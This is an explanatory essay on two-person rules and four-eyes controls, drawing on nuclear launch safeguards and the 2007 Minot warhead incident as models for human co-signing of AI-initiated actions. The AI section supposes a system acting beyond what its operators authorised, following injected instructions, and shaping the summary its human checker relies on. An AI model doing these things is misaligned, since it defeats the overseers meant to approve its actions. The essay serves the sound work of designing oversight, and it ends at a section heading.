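# Two-person rules and four-eyes controls as models for mandatory human sign-off on AI-initiated actions

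## What is a two-person rule, and what is it meant to prevent?

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in an act or in gaining access to something. Organisations adopt such rules where one person acting alone could do a great deal of harm. Armed forces use them for nuclear weapons, banks for vaults and payments, and computer operators for commands that could wreck a system. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), a US Air Force instruction on keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control, allows certain sensitive parts of a weapon system to be left unattended in a reinforced concrete vault, provided that every entrance has either two padlocks, with no individual able to open both, or a single lock that needs two separate combinations. A person alone therefore cannot get in, whatever their reason. The space behind the locks is called a "no-lone zone" because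 nobody may be alone there.

### Related controls and their names

When a two-person rule protects a vault, both people are there at the same time, with the protected item in front of them. Official definitions of the rule vary in strictness. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* requires only that no one person have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. The entry *two-person control*, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is stricter. It requires at least two authorised people to keep the material under continuous watch, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure.

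Offices seldom need two people to be in the same room. Under the four-eyes principle, a second person must review and approve what the first has prepared, but can do so hours later and in another building. Banks use a form called maker-checker, in which one person enters a transaction and a different person approves it. For example, a clerk enters a transfer to a supplier, the payment system holds it, and a supervisor releases it or sends it back. The supervisor sees a record of the transfer, but not the invoice or the supplier unless someone shows them to her.

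Segregation of duties is a broader control that divides a process among several people so that none of them runs it from beginning to end. *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners, says, for example, that a loan officer should not pay out the loan and that whoever signs cheques should not reconcile the bank's accounts with other banks. Nobody in these examples has to approve another person's action. The person who reconciles the account may discover a fraud weeks after the money has left, whereas a two-person rule is meant to stop the money from leaving.

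NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry on separation of duties, describes the two-person rule as a form of dynamic separation, which is checked at the moment of access. Static separation instead declares that certain roles conflict and that no user may act in both. Under the two-person rule, any authorised user may act first, and any other authorised user may act second.

"Dual control" is the term most likely to mislead, because bankers use it in two senses. BankersOnline's *defining internal controls* applies it to vault cash where one employee has the key and another the combination, and says people often confuse it with segregation of duties. *Internal Routine and Controls* calls that arrangement joint custody, and uses "dual control" to mean that one person verifies or approves another's work, which is the four-eyes principle. People who manage cryptographic keys use the term for two people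 operating a key together, and they pair it with split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a secret and no one knows the whole.

Dual control is paired with split knowledge because anyone who learns the whole secret no longer needs a partner. A security requirement reproduced on myctrl.tools therefore calls for both when staff handle readable keys by hand. Simply cutting a key in two does not satisfy it, because each part makes the rest easier to guess. If two people each hold three digits of a six-digit combination, for example, either can find the rest in at most 1,000 tries instead of a million.

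When a combination is split properly between two people, neither can use their share to narrow it down. Suppose the combination is 407291. The first holder gets six digits drawn at random, say 835160. The second gets 672131, chosen so that adding the two numbers column by column without carrying gives 407291. Either number alone is compatible with every possible combination, so its holder is no more likely to guess the right one than someone with neither number. NIST's term *split knowledge* covers the general case, in which a key is divided into n shares. Any k of them can rebuild the key, but k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it except possibly its length.

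### Wrongdoing and honest mistakes

A two-person rule is meant to prevent both deliberate wrongdoing and mistakes by a person acting alone. The US Air Force covers both with the phrase "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", but it applies separate surety standards to them. One requires measures against deliberate unauthorized arming or launching, and another requires measures against inadvertent arming or launching. Bank examiners also expect a second participant to verify the accuracy of the first one's work and make fraud less likely. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, mentions only insider risk when explaining the purpose of two-person control.

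A single design often does not work equally well against theft and mistakes, because the second person has a different job in each case. To prevent a theft, one of the two keyholders only has to refuse to take part, and the vault stays shut. This protection relies on an assumption that the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* states directly, that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than misconduct by one. To prevent a mistake, one of the keyholders has to notice it. If their worksheet lists the wrong box number, two honest keyholders have no reason to refuse, and they will open both locks and remove the wrong box unless one of them spots the error. Requiring two keys does not make either of them more likely to spot it.

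It is just as easy to build a control that catches mistakes but doesn't stop fraud. Suppose a colleague rereads every payment in a shared spreadsheet before the clerk sends it. She will probably catch some transposed digits, though how many depends on whether she and the clerk tend to make the same errors. She will not stop a dishonest clerk, who can send the payment without waiting for her or change the spreadsheet after she has read it. A dishonest clerk also chooses what to show her, whereas an honest one wants errors found and has every reason to show her the invoice and point out any doubtful figure.

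Partners who know each other's work well ought to be good at spotting each other's mistakes, but they are also well placed to cover for each other. NIST suggests rotating dual authorization duties to reduce the risk of collusion, which is sensible but may leave people less familiar with the task.

### Equipment and procedure

Some two-person rules make it impossible to act alone, for example by using two padlocks, while others only forbid it, for example by requiring team members to keep each other in sight. Wellerstein (2018) points out in *Two-man rule* that US missile silos use both methods, since regulations require two people and the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn.

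Procedures can allow exceptions more easily than equipment can, and sometimes they must. The US Air Force lets a team member go briefly out of sight where constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible. A momentary breach of a no-lone zone is not a violation if no individual had the opportunity to do anything incorrect or unauthorised. Someone then has to judge whether there was an opportunity, which isn't necessary with a padlock.

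Equipment can also take the place of the second person. During some maintenance at missile launch control points, once the sensitive parts have been removed, one qualified person may watch a particular door alone. Two combination locks must secure the door, and no team member may know both combinations. If the person on watch knows one of the combinations, the maintenance team must also put a numbered seal on the door and confirm its serial number with someone off site, both when they attach the seal and when they break it. The seal would show that someone had been through the door, though it would not keep anyone out.

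Banks can also build two-person controls into software. A system can place a hold on a dormant account that takes two people to lift, or refuse to change a master file without codes from two people. *Internal Routine and Controls* rates such automated methods above manual ones if staff use them "conscientiously". That condition matters because a lock or computer checks for a key or password, not directly for a second person who has thought about the matter. The manual's claim that only collusion can bypass joint custody likewise holds only if each person guards their key or combination carefully. Equipment therefore reduces the need for procedure but does not remove it. If a supervisor lends her password to a clerk before going on leave, the clerk can enter both required passwords alone.

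A two-person rule stops one person from acting alone even when that would be the right thing to do in an emergency. NIST tells organisations to consider that risk where public safety may need an immediate response.

### What the second person's value depends on

A second signature may be very useful or useless, depending on whether the signer is independent of the first person, is competent to spot a wrong act, has a trustworthy evidence channel (the screens, documents and records from which the signer judges), and has real power to refuse.

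The second signer needs to be independent of the first, but the easiest thing for a computer to test is whether they are different people. The dynamic check that NIST describes requires only that the second authorised user differ from the first. A subordinate who depends on the first signer for a promotion would pass that test, as would a close friend. Some organisations therefore exclude particular pairings. In the US Air Force, the people who control entry to a no-lone zone may not form a team with anyone inside it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces a federal control that bars staff who administer access to a computer system from auditing that system.

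The US Air Force requires the members of a two-person team to be competent as well as present. Each member must know the safety requirements of the task, have completed the training, and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. A visitor who does not qualify doesn't count toward the team and may enter only under the escort of two people who do. Two people who both hold only interim certification may not form a team.

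An able and independent checker can still approve the wrong thing if the evidence is bad. On an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, US Air Force personnel must treat any nuclear system fault that prevents electrical monitoring of a weapon's status as critical, even if only the display has failed. They isolate the weapon before looking for the cause because they cannot tell whether it is sound. Similarly, the vault's alarm detectors report independently to a remote post that is always staffed, over circuits that can detect tampering with the line. A bank supervisor who sees only the clerk's form for a payment has much weaker protection against bad evidence.

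A padlock is the simplest way to give the second keyholder the power to refuse, because that person can refuse by doing nothing. Where both people already have access, the rules have to provide that power. US Air Force teams, for example, must take immediate steps to stop an incorrect procedure and must report it. Office approvals can be much weaker. If a payment that one supervisor rejects goes to the next supervisor until somebody accepts it, no single refusal can stop it. The power to refuse is nearly as weak if a supervisor has to spend an afternoon explaining a rejection but can approve with a click.

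Meeting one of these conditions well does not make up for failing another. Even an expert checker can miss an error if the screen shows false information, and noticing the error does not prevent the payment if the checker has no way to stop it.

### Human co-signers for AI-initiated actions

An AI system with access to a company's accounts or servers can send a payment, delete a database or change a machine's settings. The proposal is to require human approval before the system can take any action on an agreed list of high-consequence actions. The system is the initiator, and each person whose approval the action needs is a co-signer. An AI-initiated action is one that the system proposes and would carry out unless a human withheld approval. Which actions belong on the list is a separate question from how the signing should work.

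In older uses of the rule, the initiator is one of the two people. In NIST's version, one authorised user acts first and a different one acts second, and in maker-checker the two are a clerk and a supervisor. If an AI system takes the clerk's place and one human must sign off, the process still has a maker and a checker but only one person. Keeping two people would require two human co-signers.

The person whom software replaces did more than fill one of the two required roles. A clerk who enters a payment may notice that it is odd before a supervisor sees it, and she knows that her name is on it and that she could lose her job over it. In a nuclear team, both members have passed a reliability programme and each watches the other. Software that takes over the clerk's task does not automatically provide these safeguards. Only the human co-signer now watches the other party and risks dismissal.

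Error and misconduct both remain dangers when an AI system initiates the action. The system can misread an instruction, as a clerk can. It can also do something its operators never authorised, or follow instructions that an outsider has slipped into its material. For the purposes of control, this resembles misconduct, whether or not a machine can be said to act "on purpose". The usual assumption that two people would both have to choose to do wrong helps less here, because a co-signer can approve a harmful action without meaning to if the request looks ordinary.

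The four conditions are also harder to take for granted when an AI system makes the request. A co-signer who reads the system's recommendation before looking at the case is no longer judging the case independently. If the organisation uses the system because it works faster or knows more than the staff, the staff may be poor judges of its work. The system may also write the summary the co-signer relies on, so that the requester supplies the information used to check its own request. And because the system can send requests all day, a co-signer who examines each one properly will delay the work.

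## How do nuclear forces keep one person from using a weapon?

The Minuteman III is the US Air Force's land-based nuclear missile, kept in underground silos. Officers in separate launch control centres monitor the missiles and would launch them if the president gave the order. Stars and Stripes (2025) described the officers working 24-hour shifts in pairs, in tight quarters 60 feet underground. Parts of the launch procedure are secret. The public accounts come from current safety rules, Air Force press material and museums that describe Cold War equipment, so some details may be out of date.

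### A Minuteman launch

During the Cold War, a launch would have begun with an alarm and a coded message over a loudspeaker, according to the National Park Service, which preserves the Delta One launch centre. The officers first check that the message is genuine by comparing a code in it with the code inside a sealed packet called an authenticator. The authenticators are in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate the order before they start to enable or launch a missile.

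One officer may sleep during a quiet shift, but both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act whenever the authenticator container is unlocked or the centre's blast door is unsecured, and usually when a visitor is inside.

The launch keys had similar protection. At the start of a Cold War shift, each officer put a padlock on the metal box that held them, according to the National Park Service's *A Day In the Life Of A Missileer*. According to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, once the officers had the keys, the commander would have called out codes to verify the message, the deputy would have repeated them, and both would then have turned their keys simultaneously at consoles 12 feet apart.

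In F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, senior code controller Christopher Picinni explains that a missile must receive an enabling code before the crew can launch it by turning keys. He compares this step to cocking a pistol. The crew must then turn a key and three switches at the same moment, and one person does not have enough hands to do that.

### Votes and vetoes from other centres

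A crew that completes all these steps has cast only one "launch vote". A launch normally takes two votes from two separate crews, so four officers in two places have to take part. According to the museum's account, the second vote could come from an airborne command post.

Other crews can also stop a launch. At least two centres must monitor each silo and be able to cancel a launch command sent to it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must begin cancelling it immediately. To give crews time to do this, the US Air Force sets a timer of at least 30 minutes on a missile that has received only one vote.

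Such a timer would have little purpose if one vote could never launch a missile, which suggests that a single vote is delayed rather than void. This is presumably so that one surviving centre could still carry out an order after an attack had destroyed the others. The published safety rules do not specify what happens when the timer runs out. If the missile would then launch, the lack of a second vote stops a rogue crew only until that point. After that, the missile stays in its silo only if another crew has noticed the vote and cancelled it.

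The Air Force guards against leaving one centre in sole control. If only one centre can still monitor a silo and inhibit a launch, its crew must normally clear the launch codes from their equipment and use a panel that holds only the inhibit code. If they don't, someone must make the missile safe at the silo. At higher states of readiness, the Air Force can put launch codes back into a lone centre, but it must then station two full crews there, and both must authenticate the order.

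In peacetime, then, losing the second centre removes the power to launch but not the power to stop a launch. A co-signing system for AI could copy this arrangement by keeping high-consequence actions blocked while a co-signer is unreachable, but still letting anyone on duty cancel one.

### Custody and maintenance

The Air Force's "two-person concept" covers the everyday work of guarding, moving, inspecting and repairing nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) applies the rule to any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. It also requires both people to be able to spot a wrong step "in the task being performed".

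The two-person requirement is much harder to meet because the second person must be able to tell whether the task is being done correctly. Suppose a guard watches a technician replace an electronic part. He has passed every background check and would notice if she tried to carry something away, but he can't tell whether she has connected the right cable, so they are not a valid team for that job. An hour later, he could form a valid team with another guard to protect the same silo. Because competence depends on the task, an organisation can't rely on a single list of approved second people.

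Some checks also need people who did not do the original work. Before the Air Force tests its missile system by simulating a launch electronically, a two-person team that did not help prepare the silo must inspect it. They physically verify that the maintenance team has disconnected and capped the cable to the first-stage igniter and removed the battery from the guidance set. If anyone enters the launch tube afterwards, a team must repeat the inspection. The inspectors look at the cable itself, so a mistaken entry on the maintenance team's worksheet would not mislead them.

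The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars people from two-person teams with access to a weapon if they have seen "Sigma 14" information, which includes ways to bypass a weapon's protections. The US Air Force applies a similar bar to people who have had access to its studies of unauthorised launch. Someone with that knowledge might be able to do harm in front of a partner without the partner recognising the harm.

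An emergency can justify acting alone. US Air Force Instruction 91-104, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), allowed people to depart from the two-person concept in emergencies that immediately threatened the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component. For example, if a fire injured one member of a team, the other could move the weapon out of danger without waiting for a replacement. Exercises of war plans did not count as emergencies. The Air Force replaced the instruction in 2020 but kept the exception, and now tells people to report such events to the local weapons safety office.

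The exception does not extend to using a weapon, which requires a valid and authenticated order even in an emergency. An organisation that wanted an emergency exception for AI-initiated actions could likewise let one person act alone to make something safe, but never to approve the action that the rule exists to control.

The Air Force also changed its stated purpose for the two-person concept. In 2013 the purpose was "to make sure that a lone individual cannot" perform an incorrect or unauthorised act, but since 2020 it has been to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is more realistic, because two people watching each other can miss an act that a locked door would prevent.

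### Coded locks and personnel screening

Two guards who agreed to misuse a weapon would defeat the two-person concept, but they would still need a code to arm it. A permissive action link, a coded lock built into the weapon, blocks the arming circuits until someone enters the right code, which the people who have the weapon normally do not have. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks installed on US nuclear weapons in Europe, partly out of concern that a host country's forces might seize the weapons.

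The earliest locks were simple combination locks. One version took five numbers, and the Air Force could give two people three numbers each, with the middle one known to both. Later locks accept only a limited number of attempts. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, for example, someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The Department of Defense nevertheless describes these locks as devices to "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. A thief with enough time and skill might get around a lock, so it also has to give guards time to recover the weapon.

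For land-based missiles, the coded lock is part of the missile system, not the warhead. Its history shows how an organisation can install a lock and then defeat its purpose. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that commanders set all the codes to eight zeros because they worried about not having them in a crisis. He said that until 1977, crews had to confirm that setting as part of their launch checklist. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. This does not clearly contradict Blair, because he was describing how commanders had set the locks, and nobody had launched the missiles. If he was right, the lock gave no protection against the crews, who all knew the code.

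The armed forces also try to keep unreliable people away from the weapons. The Personnel Reliability Program covers people who control, handle or have access to nuclear weapons, or who control other people's access to them. It includes people with access to sealed authenticators. Screening covers factors such as health, conduct and security clearance, and continues for as long as someone does the job. Commanders can remove a person whose circumstances change.

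Screening and pairing reinforce each other. If one officer in 1,000 were willing to join in an unauthorised act and the Air Force paired officers at random, both officers would be willing in about one pair in a million. If screening removed half of the willing officers, that figure would fall by three-quarters, to about one in four million. This assumes that willing officers do not seek each other out and that neither officer can persuade or threaten the other. If one can, the risk may be hundreds of times higher.

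### The president's sole authority

None of these controls gives anyone a formal veto over the president, whom the Department of Defense calls "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) distinguish the authority to order a nuclear strike from the ability to carry one out. In the United States, the two-person rule divides that ability among many people.

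Peter Feaver, a political scientist who wrote a book on the control of nuclear weapons, told PBS News Hour in 2017 that there is no two-man rule "at the very top". The president carries a code that proves a launch order is authentic, and nobody else has to approve the order. But the president cannot launch anything personally and depends on many people further down to carry it out.

Launch officers have little room to question an order. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane President". The Air Force removed him from training and began proceedings to discharge him, arguing that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. A board ruled against him, and he had to leave the service.

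Hering's question shows that launch officers verify whether an order is authentic but are not required to decide whether it is wise. This makes a missile crew a limited model for co-signing AI-initiated actions. A person reviewing a payment proposed by an AI system may be certain that the request came from that system and still not know whether to approve it. An AI system has no authority of its own to make an authentic request valid, so the co-signer has to judge the action itself.

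Some scholars want officials to exercise at least part of that judgment over the president's orders. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that an order to use nuclear weapons first should need the agreement of the secretary of defense, who would certify that it was genuine, and the attorney general, who would certify that it was legal. The case for this rule is much the same as the case for two launch officers. A president can be mistaken, ill or impulsive, and a wrong order could do far more harm than one officer's misconduct.

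Defenders of sole authority reply that a president may have very little time to decide. In Feaver's example, advisers wake the president to report that an enemy is about to launch a missile, and the president has 30 minutes to respond. Waiting for a second official could use up that time. An enemy might also be more tempted to attack if it thought that the official would refuse or be impossible to reach. Feaver calls the problem the "always/never" dilemma, because the weapons should always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never otherwise. He also doubts that the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief, would allow a rule requiring a second person's consent.

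The argument from speed is strong for retaliation but much weaker for a first strike that the United States has time to consider. Feaver himself says that a decision on preventive war would take weeks or months. It is also unclear whether shared decisions weaken deterrence. Lewis and Tertrais looked at all nine nuclear-armed states and found no evidence that adversaries regard those with collective decision-making as less credible. They are unconvinced by proposals to give Congress part of the president's authority. They suggest instead that Congress could require the president, when time permits, to consult the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, without necessarily giving any of them a veto.

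Consultation without a veto would protect against a president who had missed something, but not against one determined to go ahead. A veto might not achieve much more if the president could dismiss the official who used it, as the president could with both officials in Betts and Waxman's proposal. But a dismissal would take time and alert other people that something was wrong.

Feaver thinks informal resistance already provides some protection. He expects that the chain of command would have ample opportunity to talk a president out of a strike ordered in anger and without provocation. Lewis and Tertrais are less confident. They note that at least one submarine captain has said he would insist on confirmation and a justification for a launch order in peacetime, but they think military discipline would lead people to follow an order in the vast majority of cases. The treatment of Hering supports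 their view, because an organisation that removes people for asking whether an order is sane should not count on its remaining staff to refuse an insane one. His is a single case from the 1970s, though.

### How well the controls have worked

The strongest protection against one rogue officer is that the officer lacks the second pair of hands, the other crew's vote and the enabling code needed to use a weapon. These safeguards work even if everyone else is inattentive. Protection against mistakes comes mainly from requiring both people to understand the task and from inspections by people who did not do the work.

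No unauthorised launch of a US nuclear missile is publicly known. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the two-person rule contributed. If no officer has ever tried to launch a missile alone, the record would be the same with one key as with two. Sixty years without an unauthorised launch also doesn't rule out a substantial risk. If the chance of one were 5 per cent each year, the chance of getting through 60 years without one would still be about 5 per cent.

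The best evidence is probably secret. The US Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) describes how specialists look for ways to bypass a weapon's protections. The companies that built the parts under study may not do this work. Outsiders cannot see the results, but the Air Force acknowledges that eliminating a threat completely is "rarely feasible or economically reasonable". Department of Defense rules similarly define "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen.

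Some failures have become public. *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that in 2013 launch crews at two bases left the blast door open while one officer slept. The rule required both officers to be awake, and the Air Force punished both members of each crew. In 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base loaded six nuclear warheads onto a bomber without realising it. In 2014, the Air Force found that launch officers at Malmstrom had cheated on proficiency tests.

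In all these cases, people failed to follow a procedure that no equipment enforced. The codes and the voting system are probably more dependable. But the absence of public examples of flaws in them is only weak evidence that such flaws have been rare, because the government has much stronger reasons to hide a flaw in its launch codes than to hide that an officer fell asleep.

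## How did six nuclear warheads leave Minot despite four required checks?

In August 2007, the US Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for eventual scrapping. Staff at Minot had to replace each missile's nuclear warhead with a dummy payload before a B-52 bomber flew the missile south. The bomber carried twelve missiles at a time, six on a pylon, or rack, under each wing. On 30 August, the pilots unknowingly flew with nuclear warheads in all six missiles on one pylon.

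Four groups of people should have found the warheads before take-off, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). The Board advises the Secretary of Defense. Larry Welch, a retired general and former Air Force chief of staff, led its task force on the incident.

### From the storage building to Barksdale

The trouble began when Minot's munitions staff decided to replace one of the two pylons scheduled to be moved with another whose missiles had parts close to their expiry dates. The Board found that they changed the movement plan but not the documents crews used for daily work. Those documents still listed the original pylon, and nobody had removed its warheads.

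Other accounts differ on which document was wrong. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*, the swap appeared on informal working slides but not on the official schedule, which the crews followed. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a study for the Air Force's Air University, says that staff ignored the published maintenance schedule and relied on one inexperienced airman to pass on complex information in a PowerPoint slide. In each account, some people at Minot knew about a change that never reached others who needed it.

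One person apparently noticed the error. Senator Carl Levin said at the hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) that a deputy maintenance chief saw that the pylon's number did not match the one due to leave but did not tell his supervisor. The Air Force general giving evidence called Levin's list of failures "pretty accurate".

The breakout crew, which opens the storage building, had the first chance to find the warheads. The missiles look the same from outside whatever they carry, so someone has to look through a small window in each one. The crew was required to establish the status of every missile in the building before any other work began there, but did not do this properly. The check should take about 45 minutes. The U.S. Air Force's official timeline, *Sequence of Events*, lists the first shelter opening at 8:20 a.m. on 29 August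 and the first pylon leaving at 8:44, at most 24 minutes after its shelter was opened.

The convoy crew, which tows the pylons, also had to check the payload. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007), the crew began hooking up the trailer while the first inspection was still under way and never verified the payload. At about 9:25, the munitions control centre approved the move without checking a database that would have shown one pylon wasn't ready.

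At the aircraft, the crew chief accepted both pylons without checking them. Another crew spent most of the day attaching them to the bomber, which then stood on the flight line overnight. The aircrew arrived at 6:45 the next morning. Their instructor radar navigator was required to check every missile, but made only a spot check on the right-hand pylon, which carried dummy payloads. The bomber took off at 8:40 and landed at Barksdale at 11:23.

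The missiles stayed on the aircraft until the evening. After a crew unloaded them, the Barksdale convoy crew came to take them to storage. The convoy crew had no more reason than the Minot crews to expect warheads, but they looked through the windows as the checklist required and found the warheads between 8:37 and 8:50 p.m.

Spencer and colleagues date the flight to 31 August, but the official timeline puts it on 30 August. The U.S. Air Force appointed an officer to investigate on 31 August. The commonly quoted "nine hours" is the time between the landing and the discovery, and the "36 hours" runs from the opening of the first shelter at Minot.

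An Air Force general later told the Senate that the bomber did not have the extra guards that nuclear weapons require during its night at Minot. Newton's statement to reporters that the weapons "were always secure" is therefore hard to accept for that night. Spencer and colleagues describe the bomber as unguarded at Barksdale too. The weapons were never armed, however, and the Air Force considered a release of plutonium highly unlikely even if the bomber had crashed.

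### Why the four checks were not independent

Each of the four groups could have stopped the flight by looking through six small windows. Four such chances make a miss almost impossible only if one group's failure doesn't make the next group's failure more likely. Here, everyone believed that the missiles carried dummies, so all four groups had the same reason to think that looking was a waste of time. (A later section discusses such correlated errors in general.) According to Spencer and colleagues, even the guards at a security checkpoint let the trailers pass unexamined because they presumed that the weapons were non-nuclear.

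Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of four groups looks through the windows 99 times in 100 when it expects warheads, but only one time in ten when it expects dummies. All four would miss live warheads about once in 100 million movements when they expected warheads, but about two times in three when a mix-up led them to expect dummies.

Each group also received the missiles from people who should already have checked them. The crew chief could reasonably assume that the convoy crew had looked, and the navigator could assume that the crew chief had. None of the public accounts establishes that anyone assumed this, but the arrangement made it easy to do so.

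The two-person concept was presumably no help on the flight line either, since people apply it to weapons that they know to be nuclear.

It is unclear whether the crew chief had to check the missiles. The Defense Science Board found that a single checklist covered them whatever they carried. Spencer and colleagues write that no technical order required the Minot crew chief to check, because the mission was meant to be non-nuclear. They add that local procedure had him sign for the missiles although he had no training with nuclear weapons, whereas Barksdale gave that job to someone with nuclear knowledge. The Board is probably the better guide to the formal rule because it reviewed the directives and checklists.

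If Spencer and colleagues are right, though, the rule itself was at fault. A check that people make only when they already think a missile is nuclear cannot find a warhead nobody expects. A co-signing system would have the same flaw if an AI system's own description of an action determined how closely a human examined it, because an action wrongly described as routine would get only a routine look.

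### How routine had changed the checks

Habituation is the decline in attention when a person approves many similar requests that are nearly always harmless. At the B-52 bases, something like it had changed the procedure itself. The Defense Science Board found that crews had simplified their work over the years without adequate review of the risks. Such a shortcut saves time every day and does no harm until the paperwork is wrong. New arrivals then learn the shortened procedure as the normal one.

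The rules put the 45-minute inspection first so that nothing could leave until it was finished. To save time, however, breakout and convoy crews had made a practice of working simultaneously, so the first two checks overlapped. A trailer could then be ready to go before the inspectors had reached the pylon on it.

The base also had to mark pylons of missiles without warheads so that people could identify them at a glance. Staff had once put placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it, but by 2007 they were putting a single 8-by-10-inch sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. The Board could find no written directive that specified the markings, so nobody had broken a clear rule by reducing them. Because the markings identified the harmless pylons, the only warning on a dangerous one was the lack of a marking, and a missing sheet of paper is harder to notice than a missing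 ring of cones.

Crews had also stopped signing for bomber weapons. Previously, each group that handed over a weapon had to physically confirm its serial number and record the change of custody on a formal, signed document. The Air Force still did this for land-based missile warheads. The Board heard that the procedures differed because those warheads regularly left the base, while bomber weapons moved only within it, for exercises. The ferry flights did take missiles off the base, but those were meant to be inert, so nobody had planned for a mix-up between nuclear-armed and inert missiles.

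The checklist required breakout crews and aircrews to "verify which payload is installed", but the Board's task force found in interviews that some crews did not take "verify" to mean a physical check. A person who read a work order listing inert missiles could sincerely report having verified them. Spencer and colleagues found that a check of each missile's status had been removed from the loading crew's checklist during the previous ten years.

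The Board's interviews suggest that the problem went beyond the airmen involved in the transfer, because other crews were also confused about the procedure. Weeks after the flight, the task force still found questionable practices in bomber units. The Air Force had at first described the transfer as an isolated incident, and Newton blamed poor attention to detail and weak supervision among a limited number of airmen. Those failings were real, and Major General Douglas Raaberg, who led the Air Force's investigation, told the Senate that about 25 people had failed to perform a duty.

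The Board traced much of the drift to the end of the Cold War. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5 to 20 per cent of their time on nuclear work, and most of those who handled the weapons had never served on nuclear alert. They took weapons out, loaded and unloaded them, and put them back, and had come to regard this as an exercise. The explanation is plausible, although the Board did not measure attention or compare crews with different amounts of nuclear work. Land-based missile crews, who still had only a nuclear mission, had kept more of the old discipline, which fits the explanation but could have other causes.

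### Why inspectors had not noticed

Minot had usually received favourable inspection reports. The failures were within the inspectors' remit. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) notes that nuclear surety inspections regularly covered taking weapons out of storage, towing them, loading them and handing them to the aircrew. The task force found no inspection that had led anyone to question the informal change in custody practice. That change had made it possible for a single failure to defeat the system, a vulnerability that nuclear forces had long considered unacceptable.

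This happened partly because inspectors had no firm standard to apply. Air Force manuals had come to state what crews should achieve but not how, so inspectors and supervisors argued over what correct work looked like. The Air Force did not formally train inspectors or set formal qualifications for joining an inspection team. A separate inspection of readiness for war took place only every three years and sometimes required a bomber unit to prepare just one aircraft.

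Units also knew when inspectors were coming. An Air Force review found that commanders could have as much as 18 months' notice and used it to pick their best people and equipment. Raaberg found no evidence of such selection in the past inspections he examined, so it may explain little about Minot. But even an average crew would probably look through the windows while an inspector watched. An announced inspection can therefore show that people know how to do a check, but it is a poor way to find out whether they do it on an ordinary day with missiles they believe to be inert.

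The inspections that followed the incident also gave reason for doubt. Between September 2007 and April 2008, the Air Force inspected nuclear units 21 times and rated the result satisfactory 20 times. Inspectors from a separate defence agency took part and considered five of the units unsatisfactory, but the Air Force team decided the ratings. The Defense Science Board thought that 20 passes out of 21 would have been "somewhat incredible" even when attention to nuclear weapons was at its height.

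### The remedies and their cost

The Board recommended that the Air Force bring back signed changes of custody, with serial numbers, for any nuclear-capable cruise missile leaving the storage area. It also wanted the wing commander, the senior officer of the bomber unit, to approve every such movement, and nuclear weapons to be kept in separate buildings from missiles with other payloads.

Separate storage is probably the most dependable of these measures because it works even when a crew is careless. A crew that takes the wrong pylon from a building with no warheads still takes a harmless one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008) reported that the Air Force soon banned storing nuclear and conventional weapons in the same structure.

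A signature is useful if it makes the signer check what they are approving. Matching serial numbers against a list would not have been enough at Minot, because the crews' work documents listed the pylon they took. To catch the error, the form would have had to record the warheads as well as the missiles, or the signer would have had to inspect the payload. The wing commander's approval also depends on good information. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's account, the crews were following a schedule that the wing commander had approved.

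The Air Force also inspected its nuclear units far more often. The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) judged the risk of another unauthorised transfer to be "near zero" as long as leaders paid attention and gave clear direction. It credited the extra oversight with much of the improvement, but found that inspections had become excessive and were now doing harm. In the first eight months of 2010, Minot had only 25 days, including weekends and holidays, without an inspection, an exercise, an official visit or some other special effort.

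Eight or ten inspectors might watch two technicians do one job. Technicians complained that inspectors who missed a step while talking among themselves counted it as not done, and at least one unit failed for that reason. The same people had to prepare for each inspection, go through it and correct the faults found, and units complained that the next inspection began before they had finished. Inspection also drew experienced people away from maintenance. Nearly half of the senior sergeants in nuclear weapons maintenance were at higher headquarters, writing policy or inspecting units.

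The Defense Science Board recommended a return to one surety inspection and one readiness inspection every 18 months, with repeat visits only for failures or worrying trends. In its next review, in 2013, the board saw "important improvements" in several areas, including the inspection regime, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

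## How does separate entry and approval protect bank payments, and how was it defeated?

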